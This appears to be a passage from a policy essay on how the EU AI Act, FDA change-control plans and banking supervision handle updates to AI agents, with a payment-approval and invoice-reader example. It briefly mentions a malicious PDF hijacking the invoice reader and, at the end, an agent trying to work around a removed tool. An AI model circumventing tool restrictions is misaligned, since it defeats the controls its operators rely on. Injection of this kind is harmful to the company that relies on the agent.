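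Adding a tool to a high-risk system could affect its compliance with the AI Act. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of new functions that let a system use outside tools and act more autonomously. The effect of changing permissions is less clear. Dropping the rule that a person approves each payment would change human oversight, which is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. Raising a spending limit from $50 to $500 only changes a setting. Schnurr discusses a similar case, in which a company lowers the score applicants need to reach a shortlist, and treats it as unresolved.

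The wording is open to interpretation. Article 3(23) applies when compliance "is affected", but Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, covers any change that "may affect" it and gives a new operating system as an example. Much also depends on which changes the provider foresaw in the first assessment, so providers have a reason to describe their future plans broadly.

An agent's memory can also change its behaviour after it has been assessed. The Act exempts changes in systems that continue to learn if the provider determined and assessed those changes in advance. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes gradual drift in behaviour as the hardest case, because a provider that can't detect the drift can't tell whether its assessment still applies. The paper recommends treating an agent's stored state as a versioned part of the system, which would also give the accounts team a fixed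 memory to test.

The Act mostly applies to one system at a time. In an example from Schnurr, a hospital uses one program to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise alarms on the ward, with alarm thresholds that depend on the first program's score. An update improves the first program and stays within its approved plan. The alarms may then become less reliable, although nobody has changed the alarm program. The legal test can miss this compositional failure because neither system has had a substantial modification.

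The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical software get changes approved before making them, under its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan contains the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application.

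| Change | EU AI Act, high-risk system | FDA, medical software with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tool described and assessed in advance | Normally no new assessment | No new application if the plan covers it |
| Tool nobody foresaw | New assessment if it affects compliance or purpose | New application if the change is significant |
| Wider permission nobody foresaw | Same test, with no clear threshold | Same test |

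The FDA's approach suits a tool that the manufacturer can name, such as a connection to a particular drug database, because the manufacturer can say in advance how it will test that connection. It is hard to see how a plan could cover every tool a user might connect, or tools that the agent will write later. Banking supervisors offer even less guidance. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), which describes a self-changing agent for credit decisions, finds no US supervisory template for controlling changes in agents. It proposes turning each change the agent makes to itself into a versioned, tested and recorded update.

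### Full retests and urgent fixes

Some people want a full retest whenever the model changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) would suspend the agent at once, discard its monitor's record of normal behaviour, and let the agent return only after it passes validation again. Agents in the two highest-risk groups could not get a waiver. The paper argues that a provider's release doesn't go through the company's own change control, so without this rule an outdated approval would remain in force. Kang's and Shao's results support this, since in both studies behaviour changed while much of the agent stayed the same.

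The objection is that a retest takes time, and the old version may be more dangerous than the new one. Suppose someone discovers that a malicious PDF can take control of the invoice reader, and its maker releases a fix the same day. If the company waits two weeks for 6,200 runs, attackers have two weeks to use a flaw that is now public. Suspending the assistant avoids both risks, but only because clerks can pay invoices by hand. A hospital may have no manual substitute for its ward alarms. Requiring a full retest for every update also encourages companies to save up changes and release them together, which makes a new fault harder to trace.

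European product law already contains a compromise. According to Schnurr, the Commission's general guide to product rules treats software updates and repairs as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Even after a substantial modification, the manufacturer need not repeat tests of aspects that the change doesn't affect. The criteria in draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, are whether an update opens new routes of attack or makes known risks more likely or more harmful. A repair to the PDF reader would pass easily. But somebody still has to judge which aspects a change affects, and that judgement is often wrong for anything that enters the model's prompt.

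The company can make the judgement easier by releasing security fixes separately from new models and new tool descriptions. When a provider delivers them together, the company can install the update immediately and have a clerk approve every payment until the regression test is complete. Requiring approval is probably safer than removing the payment tool for the two weeks the test takes, because an agent may try to work around a missing tool, as one did in *Agents of Chaos*.
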